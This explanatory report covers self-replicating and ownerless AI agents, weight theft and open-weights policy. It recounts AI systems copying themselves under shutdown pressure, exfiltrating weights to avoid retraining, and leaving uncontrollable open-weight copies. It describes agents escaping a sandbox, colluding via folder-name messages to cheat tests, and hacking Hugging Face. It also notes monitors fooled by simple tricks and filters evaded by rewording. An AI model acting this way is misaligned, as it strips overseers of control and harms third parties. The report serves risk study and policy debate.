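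In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) reported tests on still smaller hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up only 4.5 gigabytes. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps needed for replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process, although the tests were simplified and left out some security steps (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns*, 2026).

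Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Soon afterwards, copies could spread to cheap connected devices such as off-brand television boxes, perhaps doubling every few days. The trend may not continue, and success in a simplified test may not carry over to real devices. Still, the projection gives a reason to doubt that self-copying agents will always need scarce and closely watched hardware.

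### Hosted agents that leave open-weight copies behind

In most of Palisade's successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly from its own machine. In some, without anyone suggesting it, the agent found that the model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face to the target instead. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6.

An agent that can do this doesn't need to copy its weights from one machine to another. It can send a small package of instructions, memory files and harness code to a suitable machine, then download the model there. This avoids a large outgoing transfer from the first machine, though the second still has to receive the model files. Hugging Face could block the download if it recognised the agent, but the request would probably look like any other user's.

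An agent that a provider can shut off can create another that no provider can shut off. Anthropic could have stopped the Claude Opus 4.6 agent at any time by closing its account. But in 29 of the 36 runs without a refusal, the agent left a working Qwen model on another machine, and closing the account would have had no effect on that copy.

The new agent would have the original agent's instructions, and perhaps its memory files, but only the abilities of the open-weight model, so it would not be a copy of Claude. In Palisade's test the difference was large, since Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of the runs it didn't refuse. A hosting provider might still detect the first agent while it was installing the second.

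### Whether models copy themselves unprompted

The agents in these experiments had instructions to spread. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 models would spread without being told to. Each model managed an online service through Kubernetes, a program that companies use to run several copies of a service. The service was the agent itself, so starting another copy meant copying the agent.

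In one scenario, heavy demand overloaded the service and the model had to restore it. In the other, an automated process kept shutting copies down, and the model had to keep the service available. The instructions never mentioned copying. The table shows the share of ten trials in which a model started more copies than the task required.

| Model | Too many copies under heavy demand | Too many copies when a process kept shutting them down |
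|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled replication. The results varied sharply with the situation. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, would have seemed very cautious if it had been tested only under heavy demand.

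The test is weaker evidence of escape than this conclusion suggests. Starting more copies is the normal way to deal with an overloaded service, and the researchers had given the agents the tools and permission to do it. In the second scenario, they counted an agent as escaping if it moved its service to a new group of copies that the process wasn't shrinking. The agent had orders to keep the service available, so moving it was also a way of following instructions. All the copies stayed inside one cluster that its administrators could switch off.

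A variant of the first scenario is more worrying because it forbade the agents from using any of the cluster's resources. Under this ban, o4-mini copied itself in 20% of trials, down from 90%. When the instructions added that the agent would be replaced if it failed, the share rose to 30%, a difference of one trial in ten. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models stopped copying entirely under the ban, but their results show that Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in every trial.

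They also report that models which reason before acting make fewer unnecessary copies. The evidence for this is good under heavy demand but unreliable in the second scenario. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same laboratory, swaps the results for Qwen3-32B with and without reasoning.

Other experiments have produced self-copying under specific pressures. Air and colleagues cite one in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. *Signals in the Noise* describes models that moved another model's weights to a different server to keep them from being deleted. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, August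 2026) reported that Claude agents in Anthropic's tests had sabotaged rival agents and escalated to self-replicating malware.

When a test does not create such pressure, models don't seem to start copying themselves. According to Air and colleagues, UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts, even though models' success rate on its replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. There is also no confirmed case outside the laboratory. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI systems had already broken out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers, but that full escape was still hypothetical. For now, a self-copying agent is most likely to come from a person who tells it to spread or gives it a goal that copying would help it achieve.

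### When a population grows

Whether such agents became a lasting problem would depend on how fast they made copies and how fast people removed them. Qu and colleagues state the condition for survival as a race, in which copies have to appear faster than others take them down. If both rates stay constant, the number of copies after t days is:

N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

Here N₀ is the number of copies at the start, b is the average number of new copies each existing copy makes per day, and d is the share of copies that people remove per day, measured as a continuous rate. If b is 0.05, each copy makes a new one every 20 days on average. At that rate, the population halves in about 14 days if d is 0.10 and doubles in about 23 days if d is 0.02. After 30 days, 1,000 copies become about 220 in the first case and about 2,460 in the second.

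Defenders can therefore shrink the population without finding every copy quickly, as long as they keep removing copies faster than new ones appear. Preventing new copies from starting works just as well, for example by fixing the weaknesses the agents exploit or by checking who rents graphics cards.

Money limits b for an agent that covers its own costs. The blog-writing agent with a surplus of $22 a week would need about eight weeks to save the $178 for another copy's first week. That makes b about 0.018 a day, so the population would shrink if rental companies closed the average account within 57 days. This estimate favors the agents because it assumes the second copy could sell as many blog posts as the first.

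An agent that steals its hardware could spread much faster. In Palisade's test, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, but a vulnerable machine was always available. Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of days, which is slower and probably more realistic. If copies double every three days when nobody removes them, b is about 0.23 per day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. If defenders removed half of all copies within 10 days, d would be about 0.07, and the population would still double in a little over four days.

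Growth at that rate could not last, because the agents would run out of machines they could break into. The formula also works poorly for small populations, where chance matters. With b at 0.05 and d at 0.02, a population that starts from a single copy has a 40% chance (d ÷ b) of dying out, even though the average population grows. If it starts from ten independent copies, the chance that all their lines die out is only about one in 10,000.

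The removal rate can also jump. Hintze points out that copies of a weight file are exact, so agents that spread by copying their weights do not evolve as living things do. Their harnesses and instructions can still change, but if most copies share the same fault, defenders who discover it might remove thousands at once.

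## Released weights or stolen weights as the start of ownerless agents

Someone or something has to start the first ownerless agent before a population of them can spread. That agent needs a model that no provider can withdraw, and it must run with nobody directing it or answering for it. The model's weights could be stolen or, if the developer has released them, downloaded. Much of the security research is about theft because developers keep their strongest models private, but far more people can download a model than steal one.

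### Four routes to an ownerless agent

A person could launch an ownerless agent on purpose by giving it some money, a broad goal and the means to copy itself, and then deleting their own passwords. If the agent ran on a hosted model, the provider could close the account it used, but an agent running on downloaded weights has no such account.

An owner can also lose an agent by accident. A small company might go bankrupt while its agent is still running on an office server, and the people winding up the business might not know about it. A hosted model would stop once the company's payments failed, but a downloaded one could run for months if the landlord kept paying for the electricity. The agent would probably keep doing its old job. There seems to be no documented case of an abandoned agent starting to spread.

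In the third route, people steal the weights. A developer can block a theft by making the weights hard to copy, but once a thief has a copy, the developer can't stop anyone from running it. The thief directs the stolen model, so an ownerless agent would result only if the thief, or someone who gets the weights from the thief, started an agent and gave up control of it.

Finally, a model could exfiltrate its own weights. It would have to gain access to them, send them past the developer's network controls and find other hardware to run on. The developer can block the first two steps, and can end the attempt by stopping inference at any time before the new copy is working. An agent that runs on an open-weight model can download its weights without breaking in anywhere. Even a hosted agent can leave an open-weight model running on another machine, as some did in Palisade's tests.

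| Route | What a hosted provider can block | What open weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate launch | The launcher's account | The launcher needs no account |
| Loss or abandonment | Access to the model, once payments stop | There is no model bill to leave unpaid |
| Theft by people | The copying of the weights | Nobody needs to steal them |
| Exfiltration by the model | The model's access to its weights, and the transfer out | The agent can download its own weights |

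### How well developers protect their weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public study of weight theft. It is based on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 attack methods, from guessed passwords and unpatched software to bribed employees and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

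RAND concentrates on weights because they contain the result of everything a developer spent on training, which for GPT-4 was a reported $78 million in computing alone. To use a model without restrictions or monitoring, a thief who has the weights needs only enough computing power to run it and its architecture, the design that specifies how the weights fit together. The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

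RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks with no particular target |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups |
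| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

At SL3, even authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, for example, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 13 days, compared with 19 minutes over a fast data-centre connection. Defenders would have much longer to notice the transfer.

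Developers don't publish their security levels. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. This is one expert's impression, but if it is right, a leading state hacking group would have a good chance of stealing weights from most of these developers.

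According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve any access to the weights in May 2026. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were not known to have one. Such a rule would make no difference for DeepSeek's published models. RAND excludes released models from its study because securing particular copies of them has no value.

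Nobody seems to have published a numerical estimate in 2025 or 2026 of the yearly chance that someone steals a leading model. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each method from 1 to 5, but they assumed an average technology company with SL1 protection, and each score applies to one operation, not to a year of attempts by many groups. RAND also warns that the public record leaves out most advanced attacks, since state hackers often go undiscovered for years.

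### The leaks so far

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time. In March 2023, while Meta was sharing the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, someone posted them online. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

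In both cases the weights got out through people who had permission to use them, so better protection against break-ins at Meta or Mistral would not have prevented either leak. The companies could have been stricter about who received the files, or let outsiders use the models only through company servers.

Both models also became public downloads, which made them open-weight in practice. The first version of llama.cpp appeared within days of the Llama leak, and anyone with the leaked files could run the smaller Llama models on a laptop. Models of that time were too weak to keep an agent going for long, so these cases are a poor guide to what would happen if a current model leaked.

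A competitor can also use distillation to take much of a model's ability without copying its files. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks, and Anthropic accuses Alibaba of using it on a large scale. If a competitor publishes a model made this way, abilities that came partly from a private model become available to everyone.

### What a stolen model could do that a released one can't

Stolen weights are more worrying than released weights mainly because each copy would be more capable. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes how agents outside anyone's control could earn money, rent hardware and hide from the authorities, and finds no decisive barrier to their doing so on a large scale. A stronger model would be more likely to succeed at each step, and small advantages multiply over several steps.

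Palisade's experiment suggests how large this effect is. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 29 of 36 runs, and the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B did so in 9 of 47. If every step in a chain had the same chance of success, agents as capable as Opus would complete three steps in a row about 52% of the time, and agents as capable as Qwen 0.7% of the time, a roughly 75-fold difference. This overstates the present gap because stronger open-weight models were already available at the time of the experiment.

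A thief might also get a model that the public has never used. Developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and some of these unreleased models have had little safety training. The safeguards on hosted models include classifiers that run separately from the weights, so a thief who copied only the weights could run the model without them.

Three things reduce the danger. The strongest models need a lot of hardware, so a given amount of money or number of hijacked machines would support fewer copies. A stolen model stays ahead only until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken several months. The people most able to steal weights also have good reasons not to release an agent that nobody controls. A government that had stolen a rival's best model, for example, would want to use it in secret, and such an agent could expose the theft.

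Even very capable models are still bad at some of the work an ownerless agent would have to do, such as earning money. 80,000 Hours describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. In four runs it made nothing. A thief who launched an agent on a model like that would probably have to pay its costs or tell it to steal.

### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

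Before a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems, it would have to act inside them without anyone noticing. METR studies this risk as "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's earlier post *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* points out that the AI itself, an insider or an outside hacker could cause one, alone or together. Theft by people and exfiltration by a model could therefore overlap, for example if an employee helped a model copy itself out.

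For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against security measures and monitoring. METR expected this to change substantially in the following months.

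The likely motive is to finish tasks, which developers train agents to do, and an agent with more computing power can finish more of them. In one case that 80,000 Hours recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to solve a problem using an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that turned out to have no credit. It searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. An agent that goes around a small limit to complete a task might go around a larger one for the same reason.

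David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude, to test what opportunities a hostile agent would have. He found that an agent could change a single setting and become much less likely to attract monitoring. Anthropic fixed this within a day. Simple tricks also worked reliably against the AI models doing the monitoring. He still thought that an agent taking enough actions to do real damage would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

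The agents were worst at staying hidden. Some encoded suspicious commands in ways that made the commands stand out more. Rein also wrote 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the good from the bad. An agent with such poor judgment might start a small deployment, but it would struggle to keep it running once people were looking for it.

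METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development so far, but the study depended on the companies' cooperation. Each company could withdraw without outsiders learning of it, and could remove private information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. The findings are therefore good evidence that small rogue deployments were possible in early 2026, but weaker evidence about how the companies compare.

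A small rogue deployment runs on the developer's own hardware, and the developer can switch it off after finding it. The agents would also need the weights to become independent of the developer.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, four months after METR's assessment, agents at OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI was using a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym to test GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet, but they could use Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access.

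According to OpenAI's technical report, from 8 July agents exploited weaknesses in Artifactory to get online. They also used it as a message board by writing notes in folder names. SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, which draws on a separate review by METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents worked together through the board and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

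The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. They found login credentials that its users had exposed on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. They took full control of at least one server and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's figures in Fortune.

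Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company could not tell whether the attacker was using a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model. The company had already closed the faults, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It first tried to study the attack with hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

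OpenAI responded to a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in the next day. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the research model. It found and shut down one more version on 29 July, ten days after the alert, although every copy was on hardware it controlled.

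In *On the Loose* (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI policy writer Dean Ball emphasises that the weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware throughout the incident. The agents did not copy their weights or try to get other computers to run on, so in the worst case someone could have unplugged the machines.

The agents did leave programs running elsewhere. One script on Hugging Face's servers checked for new instructions every five seconds and carried them out. But the script contained no model, so an agent running on OpenAI's hardware had to write each instruction. If such a script had survived Hugging Face's clean-up, it would have kept checking after OpenAI stopped inference, but no agent would have been running to write new instructions.

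On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. If OpenAI had withdrawn only the earlier agents' model, agents running on another model could have continued from the files those agents left.

The incident also shows that a provider can control the hardware and still be slow to stop an agent. The agents had been online for about 11 days when OpenAI acted on the alert, and one of its teams had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. In Palisade's much easier test, an agent installed a copy of a model on another machine in less than an hour. Agents that wanted to escape and had access to their weights would have had about 11 days to try to copy themselves elsewhere.

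If similar agents had used an open-weight model on rented servers, Hugging Face could have protected its own systems in the same way, but no developer could have stopped inference, and the agents could have moved on to another company. OpenAI predicts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many other models, including open ones, will soon be as capable as those in the incident. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

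### Launching an agent from a public download

Someone who wants to launch an ownerless agent on an open-weight model can start by downloading the weights. Having the files is usually legal, and the person can practise at home for months without doing anything unusual. If a launch fails, they can try again the next day with better instructions or a newer model. Someone with stolen weights has to hide them from a developer and a government that both want them back.

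Ball writes that he has met people, some of them "quite well-resourced", who told him they plan to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Some see it as a kind of performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe.

This is one writer's account, and Ball doesn't name the people or say how many there were. Some may have been showing off. But the account is direct evidence that the motive exists, and the people he describes would not need a developer's secrets.

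Ball also expects ownerless agents to come from other sources. They might escape during training or testing, or from a company that is using them. He thinks they are inevitable even if open models are banned. Even if he is right that no single measure can block every route, blocking some could still reduce the number of these agents or delay their arrival.

Launching a lasting agent is harder than downloading a model, because the agent also needs a harness, hardware and some way to pay its costs. Someone who launches an agent that keeps its own income gets nothing back, and may still be legally responsible for the damage it does. Most people with the necessary skills have no reason to try, but there are many such people, so even a very small share of them could be several people.

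### A comparison with invented numbers

The following example shows how the number of possible launchers affects the comparison. All the inputs are invented. Suppose 100,000 people have an open-weight model and the skill and money to launch a lasting agent on it, and each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The expected number of launches is:

100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 a year

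Suppose also that there is a 5% chance each year that someone steals a leading private model and launches one ownerless agent on it. That is an expected 0.05 launches a year, so released weights would lead to 200 times as many launches (10 ÷ 0.05). The two sources would contribute equally to the expected damage only if an average launch from stolen weights did 200 times as much damage as one from released weights.

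The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Launches a year from released weights | Launches a year from stolen weights | Damage ratio at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 10 | 0.05 | 200 |
| Only 1,000 people can launch an agent | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Each person's yearly chance is 1 in a million | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |
| The yearly chance of theft and launch is 20% | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
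| The thief publishes the weights, and 100,000 people can use them | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |

The result depends most on how likely each person is to launch an agent. Nobody has measured this chance, and it could plausibly be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, which differ by a factor of 100. By comparison, raising the chance of theft and launch from 5% to 100% would reduce the ratio by only a factor of 20. With 100,000 possible launchers and a 5% chance of theft and launch, released weights lead to more launches unless each person's yearly chance of launching an agent is below 1 in 2 million.

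The number of people who could keep an agent running for a year is also uncertain, but it is far smaller than the millions who download open-weight models. Fewer could do so with a model that needs eighteen data-centre graphics cards than with one that runs on a desktop computer. As small models improve, the number will grow even if people's intentions don't change.

In the last row of the table, a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights and putting them online. Everyone would then have access to the stronger model. With the same number of possible launchers and the same chance for each, the expected number of launches is 5% of 10, or 0.5. A thief who shares a model could therefore matter more than one who launches a single agent, and in both known leaks, the weights ended up online.

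Many launches would fail quickly, so the comparison also depends on survival rates. Suppose one in a hundred agents launched on released weights survives for a year, and half of those launched on stolen weights do. The starting values would give 0.1 lasting agents a year from released weights and 0.025 from stolen ones. Released weights would still be the more likely source, but only by a factor of four.

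Differences in ability can produce a damage ratio of 200. At the success rates from Palisade's test, an agent as capable as Opus 4.6 would complete four copying steps in a row about 310 times as often as one as capable as Qwen3.5-122B. The damage ratio could be even higher if defenders removed weaker agents faster than those agents could copy themselves, but did not do the same to stronger ones. It would be much lower if both kinds of agent mostly sent spam, or if hardware costs kept the stronger population small.

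Released weights can therefore be the more likely source of ownerless agents even if stolen weights would be more dangerous. With the starting values, it is almost certain that someone launches an agent on released weights within a year, and there is a 5% chance that someone launches one on stolen weights. A company preparing for the agents it will probably encounter would plan for ones that run on open-weight models. A government worried about the worst case might still spend more on protecting private weights, because one theft could put the strongest model beyond its developer's control.

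## Irreversible release as an argument in open-weights policy

Ownerless agents are probably more likely to start from published weights than from stolen ones, and a developer can act on that risk only before publishing. Since at least 2023, policy researchers have argued that a developer should therefore need stronger evidence of safety to release a model's weights than to host it on its own servers.

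### The argument and two early versions of it

The argument has four steps:

1. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can recall them.
2. Some of a model's dangers come to light only after release, when many people have tried it, retrained it and connected it to new tools.
3. A company that hosts a model can respond by changing or withdrawing it, but a developer that has published the weights can't.
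4. A mistaken release therefore does more damage than a mistaken decision to host, so a developer should need more evidence to justify it.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. Users re-uploaded two models that Microsoft had tried to take back, and the US government raised its concern about Fable 5 only after Anthropic had launched it. Most of the disagreement is about how much more evidence a developer should need.

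Seger, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that open release has no "undo" function. A developer can publish a corrected version of a flawed model, but people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one. Seger and colleagues thought open release had done more good than harm so far and did not claim that any existing model was too dangerous to publish, but they expected some future models to be, at least at first.

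They made five recommendations. Developers and governments should accept that some models will be too risky to publish at first. Developers should assess the risks rigorously before publishing and consider alternatives, such as giving researchers special access. Developers, standards bodies and open-source communities should agree on which parts of a model are safe to release. Governments should enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, because companies may not adopt them voluntarily.

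The second recommendation is to assess a model more thoroughly before releasing it than before hosting it, because nobody can reverse a release. The assessment should include attempts to retrain the model for harmful purposes. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose first version had a safety filter that users could easily disable. For later versions, the developer removed inappropriate images from the training data instead.

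The US government reached a more permissive conclusion a year later. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) after a public consultation that drew 332 comments. NTIA agreed that a release can't feasibly be reversed, but found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future.

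NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and restrict access only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. It also wanted the government to decide which models should be tested before release. Meanwhile, developers could keep publishing weights.

NTIA acknowledged that, under this plan, the evidence for a restriction might appear only after someone had released the dangerous model. Its solution was to watch the leading private models, since open ones tend to gain the same abilities later. It called this lag the "policymaking runway", and recent estimates mostly put it at three to ten months. A government would have to notice a dangerous ability, agree on a response and put it into force within that time.

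### What the ability to recall a model is worth

A simple calculation shows how much irreversibility matters. Suppose a model brings a benefit B in each of two periods. With probability p, it also turns out to cause a harm H in the second period. If the developer publishes the weights, the expected value is:

2B − pH

If the developer hosts the model instead, it can withdraw the model when the harm appears. It then avoids H but loses the second period's benefit:

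2B − pB

The difference, p(H − B), is the value of being able to recall the model. With B = 10, H = 100 and p = 0.05, hosting yields 19.5 and release yields 15, so recall is worth 4.5. Release is still much better than withholding the model from everyone, which yields 0, but if H were 1,000, release would yield −30.

The calculation assumes that hosting brings the same benefit as release, but some users can't send their data to another company, and others need to modify the model. With these numbers, release is the better choice if hosting provides less than about 77% of the benefit (15 ÷ 19.5). The calculation also assumes that the provider withdraws the model immediately. If withdrawal took half of the second period, recall would be worth only 2.25.

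Irreversibility therefore raises the standard for release. Whether a particular model meets that standard depends mostly on p and H, which nobody can measure well for a new model.

### When a similar model is already public

Withholding a model achieves little if people can download one that is just as dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. Their six-step method covers the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence of added risk, the ease of defending against it and the remaining uncertainties.

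Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. In their own analysis, open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but a lot in the creation of fake sexual images of real people. The first finding is now out of date, because it relied partly on a lack of evidence that attackers had used open models this way, and researchers have since built a worm that runs on an open model.

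Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used similar reasoning for its open-weight model Inkling. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company concludes that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk because people could already download models at least as capable in dangerous fields.

One answer is that small increases in risk add up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that total risk can grow substantially even if each release seems acceptable. If ten successive releases are each 10% better at hacking than the best public model before them, the tenth is about 2.6 times as good as the best public model before the first. Comparing each release with a fixed starting point would show this growth.

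The same test has to apply to benefits. If a new model adds only a tenth of the harm it otherwise would because a similar one is already public, it may also add only a tenth of the benefit. The stakes would then be smaller, but the choice between release and hosting would be the same.

Marginal risk is also hard to apply to dangers that nobody has thought of. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover these, and they leave out scenarios in which AI takes control. The second step of the irreversibility argument is largely about these unknown dangers.

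### Defence and research

Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in is the best-known case of an open-weight model helping defenders. After the safeguards on hosted models blocked its requests, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead.

Agents using GLM-5.2 analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and that neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other companies to have a capable local model ready before an attack.

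Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, also quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who blamed the safeguards for harming American competitiveness. Delangue's business depends on open models, and the company is more cautious in its own account, where it says the case is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

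Hosting companies could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance to use models with fewer restrictions. That would not have kept the attack records on Hugging Face's own machines, though, and a small company might not know that it needed approval until an attack had begun. DeGrazia's *When Frontier Models Say No* recommends that investigators use both local and commercial models, depending on the job.

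Safety researchers also need access to weights. By studying weights directly, they discovered how easily people can remove a model's refusals. A developer could give selected researchers this access without publishing the model, but the developer would then decide who could check its work.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues more broadly that governments should improve cybersecurity rather than try to keep dangerous models from criminals, an effort he considers unwinnable. He describes a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with two hosted models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Across more than 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations, and the hacker got around the flags by rewording his requests.

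The case shows that hosting is less protective than the simple calculation assumes. But better security takes time, and delaying release can provide some of that time. Defenders can fix a software flaw only once they know about it, and many owners install the fix late or never.

### Who controls the switch

The provider of a hosted model, or any government with power over that provider, can shut the model off for millions of users. Customers saw this in June 2026, when they lost access to Fable 5 for almost 19 days. Dataconomy reported that Z.ai founder Jie Tang described the release of GLM-5.2 that month as partly a response to restrictions on American AI services.

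The switch has a downside even if nobody uses it maliciously. In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance that someone withdraws a harmless model for the whole second period would reduce the value of recall from 4.5 to 3.5. A 45% chance would reduce it to zero. The loss would be greater for a hospital or a government that could not easily replace the model.

Open weights also distribute power over what models may do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model decides this alone, whereas anyone can adapt an open one. Seger and colleagues argue, however, that publishing weights gives most people little say in how companies develop AI. They suggest citizens' assemblies, oversight boards and regulation by elected governments as other ways to share control.

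Even after publication, most users of the largest models would still depend on a hosting company that could cut them off, because few people own the hardware to run them. Relying on an older open-weight model could protect users against a sudden withdrawal with less added risk than publishing the newest one. The programmer could keep an older model on her office machine and use it only when her usual provider was unavailable.

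### Loss of control

The disagreement is sharpest over agents that escape everyone's control. According to a pessimistic argument from early 2025, most research on controlling AI assumes a developer that wants to keep control, but anyone can run an open-weight model without precautions. Leading companies might also keep dangerous behaviour secret, and experts don't agree on what would count as a warning, which weakens the usual reassurance that these companies will encounter such behaviour first and warn everyone else.

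Even after a clear warning, one developer that kept publishing would be enough to make dangerous models available to everyone. An effective ban would have to cover every major country within months, and enforcing it against private copies could require extreme surveillance. The argument's conclusion was that the world had no workable plan and needed more research rather than immediate restrictions. A common reply is that careful developers' AI systems could help defend against uncontrolled ones.

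Dean Ball, who expects ownerless agents to appear whatever governments do, finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models, because these would strengthen self-defence. His argument depends on defenders gaining more from each release than the people launching agents, which nobody has measured.

Open-weight developers disagree about whether loss of control should count in a release decision. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, leaves it out because the two see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence emerges. Thinking Machines, by contrast, had an outside organisation, Apollo Research, test Inkling for scheming and sabotage before release.

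No self-copying agent has yet been confirmed outside a laboratory, which supports the framework's position. But in laboratory tests, agents have installed working copies of open-weight models that no provider could switch off. If evidence of real harm came later, a revised framework would affect only future releases.

### How current rules treat published weights

Legislators have adopted only parts of the irreversibility argument.

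| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of published weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Less paperwork for open models, but no exemption from the risk duties for the most capable |
| US federal policy | No general law on releasing weights | Encourages open models |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Same duties as for hosted models |
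| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Same duties as for hosted models |
| China's export controls | Draft from October 2026 | Exempts technology that is already public |

The EU AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token, a model the size of Kimi K3 would pass that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. Its developer would then have to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

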